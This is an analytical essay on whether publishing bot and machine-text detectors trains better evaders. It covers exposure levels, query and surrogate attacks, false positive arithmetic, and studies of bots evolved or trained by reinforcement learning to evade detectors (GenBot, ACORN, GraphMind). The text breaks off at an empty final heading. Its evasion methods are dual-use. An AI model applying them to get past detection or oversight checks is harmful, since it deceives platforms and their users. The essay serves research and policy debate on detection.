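# Whether Publishing Bot and Disinformation Detectors Trains Better Evaders

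## What bot and disinformation detectors are and what publishing one can mean

A bot detector is a program that examines a social media account and estimates whether software is running it. Related programs estimate whether a language model wrote a post, whether a video is synthetic, or whether a group of accounts is working for one operator. Platforms use these programs to decide what to remove, and researchers use them to measure how much manipulation occurs. Academics have published many of them. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) classified 236 bot detectors that had appeared since 2010.

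Publishing a detector lets other people check, repair and use it, but it also gives bot operators a copy to study. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) describes this as the "detection dilemma", in which a detector becomes easier to evade as more people gain access to it. The paper is about fake video, but people who work on bots and machine-written text face the same trade-off.

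How serious the dilemma is depends partly on what "publishing" means. It can mean posting a list of warning signs on a web page or releasing a complete trained program that anyone can run at home. These give very different amounts of help to an *evader*, meaning a bot, a text generator or an operator of either that changes the output so that a detector misses it.

### What detectors examine

A *social bot* is a social media account that passes as a person but is run wholly or partly by software. Researchers have never agreed on a definition. *Exploring social bots* (2024) collects several, from any account under even partial software control to only programs that talk to people, produce their own content and are designed to mimic them. "Cyborgs", which Cresci describes as accounts that a human and an algorithm run together, are hard to classify. The disagreement matters because most detectors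 learn from accounts that people have labelled by hand, and two labellers with different definitions can label the same account differently.

Platforms often use an even broader category. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts personal profiles set up for a business or a pet as fake accounts, even though they may involve no automation.

Most early detectors examined one account at a time, measuring *features* such as its age, its number of followers and the hours at which it posted. Botometer, a public service for checking Twitter accounts that began under the name BotOrNot, uses more than 1,200 features. Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2014), in *The Rise of Social Bots*, pointed out that bots imitate the features that help to expose them. The imitation has worked on human judges at least. Cresci reports an experiment in which hundreds of experienced social media users recognised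 older bots 91% of the time and newer ones 24% of the time. Language models have since made it easy to imitate a person's writing, and Wang and Lin (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, describe bots that adapt both their wording and their behaviour, contrary to the older assumption that a bot's habits stay fixed.

Text detectors score the writing rather than the account. Some run a post through existing language models and look for statistical patterns typical of machine output, with no training of their own. Others learn from labelled examples of human and machine text. Both kinds work poorly on posts because posts are short, so Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, averaged the scores of a user's posts to score the user.

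Detectors for images, audio and video mostly look for *artifacts*, the flaws that a generator leaves behind. Leibowicz and colleagues give the examples of teeth that disappear, lines that shift across a face and unnatural frequencies in a recording. Even if an evader removes every artifact, a human investigator can still expose a fake by other means, such as finding the original footage or showing that a politician shown in a video was abroad that day.

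Group detectors compare many accounts at once. One method that Cresci describes writes each account's activity as a string of letters, such as P for a post and R for a repost, and then searches for long sequences that many accounts share. Two strangers may easily both produce PRRP, but two hundred accounts that share the same run of several hundred actions probably have one operator. By 2018 researchers were publishing more new group detectors than single-account ones, partly because a well-made bot can look human on its own and still act in sync with related bots. The method can also mistake a devoted fan club for automated accounts.

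These programs look for deception about who or what is behind a post and don't check whether the post is true. "Disinformation detector" is a loose name for them, since a bot can spread accurate news and a sincere person can spread a lie.

### One account, one score

*Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (Katyal, 2026) builds a simple detector from profile data, and its averages for people and bots are enough to sketch an even simpler one. The rules, points and account in the sketch below are invented. The account is 300 days old, follows 1,200 accounts, has 80 followers, posts 40 times a day, has a customised profile and has no verification badge.

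| Feature | People, on average | Bots, on average | Rule | Points for this account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | 2,420 days | 1,429 days | 0.25 if under 1,500 days | 0.25 |
| Accounts followed per follower | 1.5 | 14.6 | 0.25 if above 5 | 0.25 |
| Posts per day | 4.8 | 25.7 | 0.15 if above 15 | 0.15 |
| Default profile left unchanged | 22% | 60% | 0.20 if unchanged | 0 |
| Verified badge | 46% | 1% | 0.15 if absent | 0.15 |

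The points add up to a *detection score* of 0.80. The detector's owner sets a *threshold*, and the program flags any item that scores above it. With a threshold of 0.5, the program flags this account.

Now suppose the operator has seen the table. He cuts the account to ten posts a day, which lowers the score by 0.15, and unfollows 880 accounts so that it follows four for every follower it has, which lowers the score by another 0.25. The score is now 0.40 and the account passes. The table acted as a *training signal*, meaning any feedback from a detector that shows an evader which changes make detection less likely. He can't change the account's age, but he can buy an older account, and Katyal notes that a grey market for these exists.

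Katyal's real detector is a random forest, a set of 300 decision trees whose averaged votes give the score. It uses 24 features. It learned its own rules from 1,702 labelled Twitter accounts, and Katyal tested it on another 730. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 277 of the 314 bots and wrongly flagged 14 of the 416 people. These results deserve somewhat less weight because the data date from 2017 and 2018, before Twitter (now X) sold verification badges. Almost half the people in the sample have a badge, so the sample seems to consist more of prominent users than ordinary ones.

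### Why a small error rate can still be too large

A *false positive* is a genuine person or text that a detector wrongly flags. For example, a woman who joined 200 days ago to talk about her football club, posts 20 times a day and has never changed her profile settings would score 0.75 on the invented detector. She would lose her account, or at least have to argue to keep it.

Katyal's detector wrongly flagged 14 of 416 people, a false positive rate of 3.4%. Bots made up 43% of his sample, but Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) estimates that fake accounts were about 5% of Facebook's daily active people in the last quarter of 2025. Among 100,000 accounts with that mix, a detector with Katyal's error rates would catch 4,410 of the 5,000 fakes and also flag 3,230 of the 95,000 genuine users, so some 42% of the flagged accounts would belong to real people. If fakes were 1% of the total, that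 figure would rise to 79% at the same error rates, because there would be fewer fakes to catch and more genuine users to flag by mistake. The imbalance is far worse for fake video because, as Leibowicz and colleagues observe, millions of genuine videos exist for every synthetic one.

Raising the threshold protects genuine users but lets more bots through. It also helps evaders, since a bot scoring 0.80 needs to lower its score much less to get below a threshold of 0.7 than one of 0.5. No threshold is neutral. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, found published studies that used Botometer thresholds as far apart as 0.25 and 0.76. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) argues that a researcher who expects many bots will choose a low threshold, find many bots, and so measure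 little more than that expectation.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the precision of the company's enforcement on Facebook, meaning the share of its actions that were correct, at about 91% in the first half of the year. Roughly one action in eleven was therefore a mistake, though the figure covers every kind of rule-breaking, not just fake accounts.

Because thresholds vary so much, researchers usually compare detectors by *AUROC*, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine item. Suppose a detector scores four bots at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five people at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. That makes 20 pairs of one bot and one person. The bots at 0.9 and 0.8 outscore all five people, the bot at 0.6 outscores four, and the bot at 0.3 outscores three. The bot scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs,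 so the AUROC is 0.85. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.0.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also measured an AUROC of 0.85 for Botometer, on 4,134 accounts of which 40% were bots. When they resampled the accounts so that bots made up 15%, an estimate of the real share on Twitter, the AUROC stayed at 0.85. The area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects what share of flagged accounts are bots, fell from 0.77 to 0.50. AUROC is a fair way to test whether an evader has weakened a detector, but it is much less useful for judging whether anyone could safely use that detector on a whole platform.

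AUROC also drops for reasons unrelated to evasion. Trokhymovych and colleagues had language models impersonate real Reddit and Telegram users, and trained new detectors on the results. The new detectors reached an AUROC of up to 0.97 on fresh posts of the same kind, while five others scored between 0.60 and 0.70. The best new detector scored about 0.72 on posts by language-model bots that had operated on Twitter. Those bots were unfamiliar to the detector but had not been trained against it, and a detector that fails on this year's bots may be failing only because they are unfamiliar.

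### Five levels of exposure

Leibowicz and colleagues ranked the ways of keeping or sharing a detector by *exposure level*, meaning how much of the detector outsiders can access. Their ranking has five levels and, though developed for video, applies well enough to bots and text.

The most open form of publishing is sharing the trained model. Outsiders get the detector's design and its weights, the numbers in a neural network that are set during training, so they can run it privately on their own machines as often as they like. This access to the internals is called *white-box access*. Leibowicz and colleagues expected that any determined adversary with such access could hide the artifacts the detector looks for.

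The next most open option is to allow open queries. Outsiders cannot see inside the detector, but they can submit nearly unlimited items and read the answers, which is called *black-box access*. BotOrNot worked roughly this way and received over a million requests in its first two years (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016, *BotOrNot*). A more recent tool, from the detection company Pangram, is a browser extension that scans posts as the user scrolls past them (Spero, 2026, *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*). An evader can use any such service to test altered copies of a post until one passes.

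The middle step is to publish a full description of the detector but withhold its trained weights. An evader then has to train a *surrogate detector*, a stand-in for the original, and hope for *transfer*, meaning that evasion learned against the stand-in also works on the original. Leibowicz and colleagues thought that only well-resourced groups would manage this, because it takes engineers, data and computing power. That was reasonable for large video models, but not for a detector like Katyal's, which uses standard software at its default settings and which an ordinary laptop could train in moments.

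Under controlled access, the detector's owner vets each user, may limit the number of queries, and can revoke access. Users are the weak point. Leibowicz and colleagues imagine an intelligence service that steals a reporter's password and tests its next campaign on the detector until the owner notices the traffic and locks the account.

A detector is least exposed when one organisation uses it privately, does not reveal that it exists, and never lets outsiders infer its verdicts. Even then, it may not work. In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition that Facebook funded, one leading entry correctly classified about 83% of Facebook's own test videos but about 57% of videos from real users, who had not set out to fool anyone. Random guessing would get 50%. Another leading entry fell from 82% to 65%.

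Few platform detectors are private in this strict sense, even when the company keeps the code secret. Meta told the UK Parliament that it acted on about 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, and that its automated systems found 99.9% of them before any user reported them. (That percentage doesn't include fakes Meta missed.) Every operator who loses an account learns something from the loss. Leibowicz and colleagues therefore count fast automatic action by a platform as a form of open query. They treat delayed action as a weaker signal and overall statistics as no signal.

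### Training data and lists of signs

Two other kinds of release don't fit on this ladder, and one is the training data. Leibowicz and colleagues mention data mainly as what an untrained design lacks, but researchers often publish data separately, and each dataset has its own exposure level. For example, anyone can download an unlabelled sample of 100 accounts from TwiBot-20, a widely used collection covering 229,573 Twitter users, but the labelled set requires an application. According to *Detection and impact estimation of social bots in the Chilean Twitter network*, TwiBot-20's makers kept only accounts on which at least four of five annotators agreed, and the annotators followed written criteria such as repeated, nearly identical tweets and links to phishing sites. Katyal's data are on a public website with their labels, and he has also released his code. Anyone who combines the two has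 something very close to his trained detector, even if he never posts the detector.

The other kind of release is a plain-language list of telltale signs. Wikipedia's editors keep a guide to spotting machine-written articles. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* reports that they advise looking for several signs together, since people sometimes write this way too. In a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Wikipedia: Signs of AI writing*, the editors ask readers not to treat the signs as the problem to fix, because that "could just make detection harder".

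An evader needs no machine learning to use such a list and can simply paste it into a language model's instructions as things to avoid. Trokhymovych and colleagues did something similar by hand when making their fake posts. Long dashes and curly quotation marks are well-known marks of machine text, so they replaced them with short dashes and straight quotation marks unless the person they were imitating used them. It is harder to say how much a list helps against software, since a trained detector may rely on patterns that no human reader would think to write down.

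### Four separate claims

Publishing a detector trains better evaders only if the detector contains a signal evaders can use, they would not otherwise have that signal, and they use it. Evidence for one of these conditions is often not evidence for the next. Even if all three hold, publishing may still be the right choice, because it also helps defenders.

1. **A published detector carries a usable training signal.** Experiments can test this directly. A researcher takes a detector at some exposure level, trains an evader against it, and measures how far the detector's performance falls. The answer may well differ between a full trained model, which shows exactly which change lowers the score, and a website that returns only "bot" or "human".

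2. **Evaders would lack that signal otherwise.** Katyal denies this about his own paper. He admits that his features could guide someone who wants to build a stealthier bot, and justifies the disclosure on the ground that earlier work had already published them and that buying aged accounts is a known trick. Operators also get feedback from every account a platform removes, and they can build surrogates. If those sources are nearly as good as the published detector, withholding it achieves little.

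3. **Evaders use it.** Laboratory results can't settle this, because a researcher who trains an evader shows only what an operator could do. Cresci describes successive waves of more convincing bots and attributes them to developers' reactions to successful detection. That may be right, but the developers could have been reacting to losing accounts without ever opening a paper.

4. **The harm exceeds what defenders gain.** Stray, Ovadya and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology*, set the two sides against each other: journalists and civil society groups want detection tools, and wide access may make those tools work less well. Defenders also gain when outsiders find a detector's mistakes, including the genuine users it wrongly flags, and when they produce evasive examples for *adversarial training*, which means retraining a detector on examples made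 to fool it. A detector could help evaders a good deal and still be worth publishing, if it helps defenders more.

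## How a detector becomes a training signal

Evading detection is useful to a bot operator only if his messages still reach people, so he looks for changes that lower the detection score while losing as little of the message or its reach as possible. A detector helps him to the extent that it makes such changes easier to find.

### The evader's problem

Call the original item *x*, which could be a post, a video or a whole account, and call an altered version *x′*. Write *s(x′)* for the altered version's detection score and *t* for the threshold. Altering the item has a cost *c(x, x′)*, which covers money, lost meaning and lost audience. The evader wants the *x′* that

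minimises *c(x, x′)* while keeping *s(x′)* ≤ *t*.

The operator of the invented account got under the 0.5 threshold partly by cutting his posts from forty a day to ten. If he had bought a verification badge instead, he would have reached the same score while still posting forty times a day.

Lowd and Meek posed a problem of this kind in 2005. Building on their work, *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) showed that an evader can sometimes find close to the smallest change that gets past a detector, using a manageable number of queries. This is possible even for some detectors that nobody could efficiently reconstruct from their answers, because the evader needs to find only one such change.

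The cost term also helps the defender. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) uses a model in which people change their features only if passing is worth more to them than the change costs. A defender therefore only needs to make lowering the score cost more than the bot earns. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011), an account of Facebook's defences, concluded that a platform should pick features partly by how expensive they are for an attacker to change, whereas a textbook approach would consider only accuracy. A supply of new internet addresses, for example, costs an attacker more than new wording.

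An account, unlike a single post, has to avoid detection over time. *Socialbots on Fire* (Le, Tran-Thanh and Lee, 2021) defines a social bot's goal as the reach of its followers multiplied by one plus the time until a detector catches it, with the detector checking the account after every fixed number of actions. A bot that can reach 1,000 people and lasts nine time steps scores 10,000, while one that reaches 3,000 and is caught at the first step scores 6,000. Reach and survival conflict because the quickest way to gain followers is to interact constantly with strangers, which also makes a bot easier to detect.

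### What each kind of access gives

An evader who has a detector's internals can calculate how to change an item to evade it. For a neural network, a single calculation gives the *gradient*, which is how much the score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the usual white-box attack as an optimisation problem much like the one above, with a limit on how much the altered item may differ from the original. Some builders of fake media were already doing something similar for other reasons. Leibowicz and colleagues explain that one of the main ways of making a generator at the time was to train it against a second network, which was trained to distinguish the generator's output from real media. A published detector can take the place of that second network.

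Gradients are less useful for text than for images, because an evader can make an image one per cent brighter but has to replace a word with another real word that keeps the meaning. Bots have a similar difficulty, since an account cannot post half a reply. Evaders have ways round this, and later sections give the results, but using a detector's internals to produce a working evasion is harder for posts and accounts than the image research suggests.

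Someone with a copy of the program can test slight variations of a fake on it without limit, even if they never look inside it. Stray and colleagues point out that if the release includes the training data, they can also look for kinds of fake that the detector was not trained on.

An evader who can't see a detector's internals has to learn from its outputs, and he learns much more from a numeric score than from a label. Suppose the operator of the invented account can't see the points table but can submit altered versions of the account to a public checker. He has four things left to change and tests them one at a time. Moving to an older account brings the score to 0.55, as does unfollowing people. Posting less brings it to 0.65, as does a badge. After four queries he knows what each change is worth. If the checker returns only "bot" or "human", all four answers are "bot", and he can't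 tell whether any of the changes helped.

In this example any two changes are enough, so his fifth query would succeed anyway. Botometer has many more features, and searching through combinations of them is much slower without a score.

Research on image classifiers gives some idea of how much more useful scores are to an evader than labels. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the best attacks need a few dozen queries when they can see scores and thousands when they see only labels. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) also treats scores as generally the stronger kind of feedback. Hiding the score still slows an evader down, but it is a weaker protection than it was in 2017 because label-only attacks have improved. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the original label-only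 attack needed over 100,000 queries, while one of its successors reached a standard level of success with a median of 328.

A written description of a detector narrows an evader's search but gives no feedback on any particular item. Someone who reads that a detector looks at account age, posting rate and the ratio of follows to followers knows he needn't change the profile picture. He doesn't know the cut-offs, so he has to leave a wide margin. If the detector would let him post fifteen times a day, he might drop to five to be safe and lose two-thirds of the output he could have kept. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) reviews formal models of this kind of partial knowledge, including one in which people respond to a version of the rule that is off by some random amount. NIST calls the whole range between full knowledge and almost none "gray-box" access.

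### Trying until something gets through

An evader can get past a detector through repeated attempts, even without learning anything from them. Leibowicz and colleagues imagine someone hidden among a platform's users who keeps resubmitting a fake with tiny alterations. They calculate that this person would need 1,000 variations on average to get past a detector that is 99.9% accurate.

The calculation assumes that the detector misses one variant in 1,000 and that each miss is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* variants passes is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 2% for twenty tries and 63% for 1,000. Evaders would need 1,000 tries on average, though half would succeed within 693. Real detectors usually miss far more. Katyal's missed 37 of 314 bots, about 12%, and at that rate at least one of twenty independent tries would pass 92% of the time.

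But misses are not independent, because the variants of one video share a face, a voice and a generator. If the detector caught the first 500 because of something in the voice, it will very likely catch the next 500 too. Katyal's 37 missed bots were different accounts, so his figure doesn't show how often a caught bot would evade detection on a second attempt.

Suppose 99 fakes in 100 have no variant that passes, and the remaining one has a weakness that lets through a tenth of its variants. The detector still misses one variant in 1,000 overall.

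| Tries on one fake | Chance of success, independent misses | Chance of success, clustered misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |

Clustering helps the defender here. Persistence stops helping after a few dozen tries, and someone set on getting one particular video past the detector will most likely fail however long he keeps trying.

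The reverse is true for an operator who has many posts to make and no attachment to any of them. Suppose one *style* of post in 1,000 always passes and the others never do. He needs about 1,000 tries to find that style, and then everything he writes in it passes, so 100 successful posts take about 1,100 tries. If each post instead had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of passing, they would take about 100,000. Bot operators look more like this second kind of evader, since they rarely care which phrasing carries the message. Leibowicz and colleagues expect this kind of blind spot, because even a secret detector does badly on types of fake that were absent from its training data.

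An evader can test his own copy of a detector without risking an account. On a live platform, Debenedetti and colleagues argue, flagged queries matter more than total queries, because ordinary posts carry almost no risk while each flagged one brings the account closer to suspension. They counted an account as used up after seven violations, when Meta's published rules impose a one-day restriction. A standard label-only attack on a commercial detector of sexual images made 172 flagged queries per image, which would use up 25 accounts. Their own version, designed to be flagged less often, made 79 and would use up 12.

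For the 99.9% detector, the same arithmetic gives 999 flagged tries and 143 accounts for one success. The estimate is rough, and probably too high for a patient operator, who could wait out a one-day restriction. Still, it shows why a public checker that uses the platform's own detector would help operators so much, since their failed tries there would have no consequences.

### Building a stand-in

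An evader who cannot reach a detector, or can't risk being caught by it, can train a surrogate and practise on that. Katyal's public data and code would be enough to train a simple one. Le and colleagues trained a detector for their bots to play against, using about 15,000 labelled Twitter accounts from a public repository and ten simple features, such as the number of replies and the ratio of retweets to tweets. It scored nearly 90% on F1, a measure that combines the share of bots caught with the share of flags that are correct. They built it to represent the platform's side, but an operator could build the same thing for his own use.

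Practicing on a surrogate detector is useful only if the evasion also works against the target. It often does, and NIST attributes this to models trained separately for the same task tending to have overlapping decision boundaries. For example, if two detectors have both learned to flag young accounts with lopsided follow counts, both will miss an old bot account with balanced counts. NIST also cites work which found that transfer depends on the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity.

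Transfer is still unreliable, and Debenedetti and colleagues describe its success rates as limited, but it can be useful to an evader anyway. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one in five variants that pass the stand-in also pass the real detector. The evader then needs five live tries on average, four of which get flagged, so under the seven-violation rule he hasn't yet used up an account. He can improve the stand-in by training it on the real detector's verdicts, but then he has to submit more items that get flagged, which again puts his accounts at risk.

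Withholding a trained model therefore withholds only part of the signal. How much stays private depends on how far the detector relies on information outsiders can't see. Stein and colleagues list two advantages Facebook has over attackers: feedback from users, such as spam reports and rejected friend requests, and knowledge of what is normal across the whole network. A surrogate trained on public profiles can't learn either. Leibowicz and colleagues imagine Facebook and a hostile intelligence agency each training the same published design on their own data. The agency's fakes then get through far more often than before, but not always, because the two copies fail in slightly different places.

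### What leaks when nothing is public

A platform that publishes no model, description or data still has to act on what it finds, and people notice those actions. Hardt and colleagues, whose 2016 work started much of the research on gaming classifiers, wrote that "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", partly because outsiders can learn a rule from its results. Ghalme and colleagues give the example of SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company, whose secret formula a public project tried to reconstruct from records that volunteers donated about themselves.

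Leibowicz and colleagues rank a defender's possible actions by how much they give away:

- **Strongest signal:** the platform immediately removes, labels or demotes a particular item.
- **Strong signal:** someone acts on a particular item later or elsewhere. The platform may remove it after a delay, a journalist may expose it, or a prosecutor may use it as evidence.
- **Weak signal:** the platform acts against a user or group after a delay, without identifying the item responsible.
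- **No signal:** the defender reports only overall statistics.

Any explanation of how the defender spotted the fake adds to the signal. The strength of the signal varies widely in practice. If a warning label appears on one post within seconds, the operator has only that post to examine. If the platform instead waits a week and then suspends an account that posts forty times a day, without giving a reason, the cause could be any of 280 posts, the profile, the follow list or the address he logged in from.

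Facebook's early fight with phishers (people who trick users into handing over their passwords) shows that operators can learn from enforcement alone, without published research. Stein and colleagues describe messages with predictable subject lines, which were easy to filter. The phishers then broke up the text with punctuation, formatting code and images. When Facebook turned to internet addresses and users' spam reports, the phishers had to send their messages through networks of hijacked computers.

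Stein and colleagues wanted attackers to take longer to respond to a working defence. One method was to hide the defence, for example by leaving a suspected phisher's messages visible only to him. This nearly eliminates the attacker's strongest signal, at least until he checks from another account.

In a later case, Meta showed a new warning to Instagram accounts it suspected of automation and blocked their web requests until they acknowledged it. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns which response works best for each account. The system chose the new warning 13% of the time in a two-week test in spring 2023, but only 4% of the time a month later. In the logs, some abusive accounts resumed their traffic almost as soon as the warning appeared.

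These were mostly scrapers, which copy data in bulk, and they had learned to get past the response, which is different from learning to avoid detection. Scraping also kept falling that month, by 24%. So the leak happened quickly, but the defence was still worth having.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Leibowicz and colleagues note that people may not believe a video is fake if nobody will explain how they know. Hiding the rule can also increase the defender's own errors. In Ghalme and colleagues' model, the defender designs a rule expecting people to respond to it sensibly. If the rule is hidden, people respond to their guess at it instead, and small mistakes in the guess can put many of them on the wrong side of the rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) reaches a similar result for people who respond to a blend of past versions of a rule.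 In the worst case, hiding the current version multiplies the number of mistakes the defender makes.

Neither model is about bots, and both assume that everyone is trying to game the rule a little. Their results apply best to honest people near the threshold. An operator with 200 accounts can learn what the platform punishes from up to 200 cases, while an ordinary user has only one. Ghalme and colleagues found the same imbalance in data on loan requests, where secrecy most harmed people with few social connections to learn from. The football fan with a score of 0.75 would pass the invented detector if she customised her profile and posted fifteen times a day instead of twenty, but she cannot know that.

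## Bots trained against account detectors

Several research groups have built bots, run detectors on them and counted how many went undetected. Some bots learned from a detector's published method, some from its verdicts or scores, and some only from the behaviour of real people.

### Evolving a group that behaves like people

The earliest of these experiments targeted a group detector that writes each account's activity as a string of letters and looks for long shared sequences. Such a detector can describe a group with a *similarity curve*, which gives, for each number *k*, the length of the longest sequence that at least *k* of the accounts share. The curve falls quickly as *k* grows when the accounts belong to people, but stays high when they are bots run by one operator.

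Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, describe GenBot, a genetic algorithm that produces groups of bots with a human-looking curve. It starts with 30 identical groups, in which every account has the same unnatural history of 2,000 actions, with one long block for each type of action. In each of 20,000 rounds, it randomly alters a few actions, splices part of one account's history into another's, and moves accounts between groups. It keeps a change only if the change moves the group's curve closer to that of 3,474 real Twitter users, whom researchers had confirmed as human by asking them questions and reading the replies.

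The area under the final groups' curve was 4,079, close to the 3,961 for real users. The best earlier method of imitating human activity had reached about half the real users' figure.

Cresci and colleagues then mixed evolved bots with real users and ran three detectors on them. The group detector had caught 86% of ordinary bots without flagging any real users. It caught 21% of the evolved bots and wrongly flagged 20% of the real users, which is no better than chance.

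GenBot clearly beat only the detector whose own measure it had optimised. The researchers report that the other two detectors also failed, but one caught 36% of the evolved bots, the same share as of ordinary bots, so evolution had not helped the bots evade it. The other was 49.5% accurate on the evolved bots, and there is no figure for ordinary bots to compare this with.

GenBot never queried that detector. Building it required knowing what the detector measures, which published papers explain, and having a sample of human activity, which is also public. This is the middle level of exposure, where an evader has a description of the detector but not the trained model. In this case the description was almost as useful as the detector itself, because the detector relies on little besides the curve.

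The evolved bots' actions were too random. On a measure of unpredictability that runs from 0 to 1, the bots scored about 1.0 and people averaged 0.8, since people favour some kinds of action over others. A detector that also checked for this would expose the bots. An operator could add the same check to GenBot's goal, but Cresci and colleagues did not test this. GenBot also produces only a schedule of actions, so someone would still have to write 2,000 sensible posts and replies to fit it.

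### Learning from being caught

Le and colleagues trained their bot, ACORN, against their stand-in detector using *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn rewards. One part of ACORN chooses the next action (post, repost, reply or mention) and another chooses whom to approach. For each new follower, ACORN receives a reward equal to the extra reach that follower brings. During training, the detector checks the bot after every 20 actions, and the run ends if it flags the bot. ACORN never receives a score from the detector, so it learns to avoid detection only because being flagged stops the rewards.

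The researchers trained ACORN on computer-generated networks and tested it on 90 networks of real Twitter users who had spread popular news articles in early 2021. 98% of the ACORN bots were still undetected after winning over every user in a network, compared with 64% and 56% for two comparison bots. Le and colleagues report overall gains of up to 40% in undetectability and up to 18% in influence.

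Both comparison bots chose actions with the same learned routine as ACORN and differed only in choosing targets by a standard rule. Every bot in the comparison was trained against a detector, so ACORN's gains show how much patient targeting helps, not how much that training helps. The comparison bots pursued the most-followed users early, and in the simulation such users may take three attempts to win over. ACORN won over ordinary users first, and had less reach than the other bots while its following was small.

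The detector was also easier to evade than its F1 of nearly 90% suggests. All ten of its features count or compare the bot's own posts, replies, reposts and mentions, so the bot controls every one. The detector doesn't use the account's age, which is much harder to change.

Jin and Liao (2025), in *Prevention Is Better than Cure*, built a more realistic simulation on this work and found that the assumption in ACORN that bots gain followers only by interacting with people is wrong. In TwiBot-22, a public dataset of a million Twitter accounts, genuine users had followed bots 153,763 times, and in 63% of those cases the bot had never interacted with the user. Following people was also a much better way to gain followers than reposting their posts or mentioning them, but ACORN's bots could not follow anyone. The 18% gain in influence is therefore weak evidence about bots on Twitter.

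In the newer simulation, the bot can also follow accounts, create lists, wait a day or edit its profile. It receives its detection score after every step and is rewarded when the score drops. The evader also has the detector's full training dataset. For profile edits, the researchers trained a surrogate model to reproduce the detector's scores, then a second network to pick profile details, such as the lengths of the username and description, that lower the surrogate's score.

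They tested five designs against two detectors. One was a random forest with 145 features, many from Botometer. The other was a *graph neural network*, which scores an account partly by the accounts it is connected to. The detector checked each bot every ten steps for up to 500 steps and suspended it if the score passed 0.5. The table gives the share of bots that survived when survival was their only goal.

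| Bot design | Survived the random forest | Survived the graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Basic bot, adapted from ACORN | 86.7% | 58.5% |
| Adds lists and waiting | 81.8% | 85.9% |
| Adds lists, waiting and profile editing | 94.0% | 60.0% |
| Adds lists, waiting and preselected targets | 99.7% | 48.8% |
| All additions | 99.0% | 49.0% |

The study's headline survival rates, 99.7% and 85.9%, come from different designs. The first almost always survived the random forest but did worst of all against the graph network, even though the researchers had retrained it for that detector. The second survived more than 80% of the time against both, so it would be the better choice for an operator who doesn't know which type a platform uses. His survival rate would be up to 18 percentage points lower than if he knew the detector and could choose the best design for it.

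Both detectors performed poorly before any bot tried to evade them. Their F1 scores on TwiBot-22 were 50.1% and 57.5%, so they missed many bots, flagged many people, or both. The labels may be part of the problem, because experts labelled only 1,000 of the million accounts and software derived the rest by combining the predictions of 15 existing detectors. The random forest caught bots only at the first check, so it never caught a bot that got through its first ten steps.

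An operator with a message to spread needs its bots to get views as well as survive. When the reward also counted views, the share of bots surviving the graph network fell from 85.9% to 18.8% for the design with lists and waiting, and no design exceeded 60%. As many as 98.6% still survived the random forest.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of these bots but also flag many more real people. The bots that did best against the graph network had an average score of 0.115. Lowering the network's threshold from 0.5 to that level would raise the share of real people flagged from 9.2% to 42.7%.

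In *Adversarial Botometer*, Najari, Rafiei and colleagues (2024) also used a detector's feedback to reward a bot that writes replies, but they report no evasion rate. Despite the title, the detector was their own text classifier, not the Botometer service.

### Building a human-looking network

Some evaders are trained without a detector. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed that botnets run by language models write convincingly but have badly formed social networks, which a graph network can use to detect them. In the simulated botnets they examined, most bots were isolated, and fewer than 2% of pairs were connected by any chain of follows. Facebook users, by comparison, are on average 4.7 steps apart.

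GraphMind trains a small language model on real connections between human users in TwiBot-22. One part of the training teaches the model to vary how it interacts with an account according to how close the relationship is. The other teaches it to build chains of follows up to six steps long, with rewards for longer chains, for linking people with similar profiles, and for passing through popular accounts. The rewards do not depend on detection scores. The resulting network of 1,000 bots had an average distance of 4.77 steps between accounts. Each network took about 18 hours to build on one gaming graphics card.

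The researchers mixed the bots with 1,000 real users and ran detectors that had trained on TwiBot-22. A basic graph network classified 61.9% of accounts correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The same detector had scored between 72.7% and 80.5% on three earlier simulated botnets, one of them EvoBot. But 61.9% was the lowest result among five graph detectors. The other four scored between 70.7% and 76.8%, and two of those did about as well on GraphMind as on TwiBot-22 itself. (That comparison is rough, since bots are a small minority in TwiBot-22 and half of the accounts here.)

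The fairest test of GraphMind compares it with a version that has had its training removed. Three of the graph detectors classified 86% to 88% of accounts correctly when both parts of the training were removed, but only 71% to 74% when both were included. The two versions were equally unfamiliar to the detectors, so the drop in accuracy is probably due to the trained version's more human-looking network.

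However, the bots only had to follow one another. Nobody tested whether GraphMind could get real people to follow its bots, and on a live platform a thousand accounts connected mainly to each other might stand out.

### Rewriting an existing account

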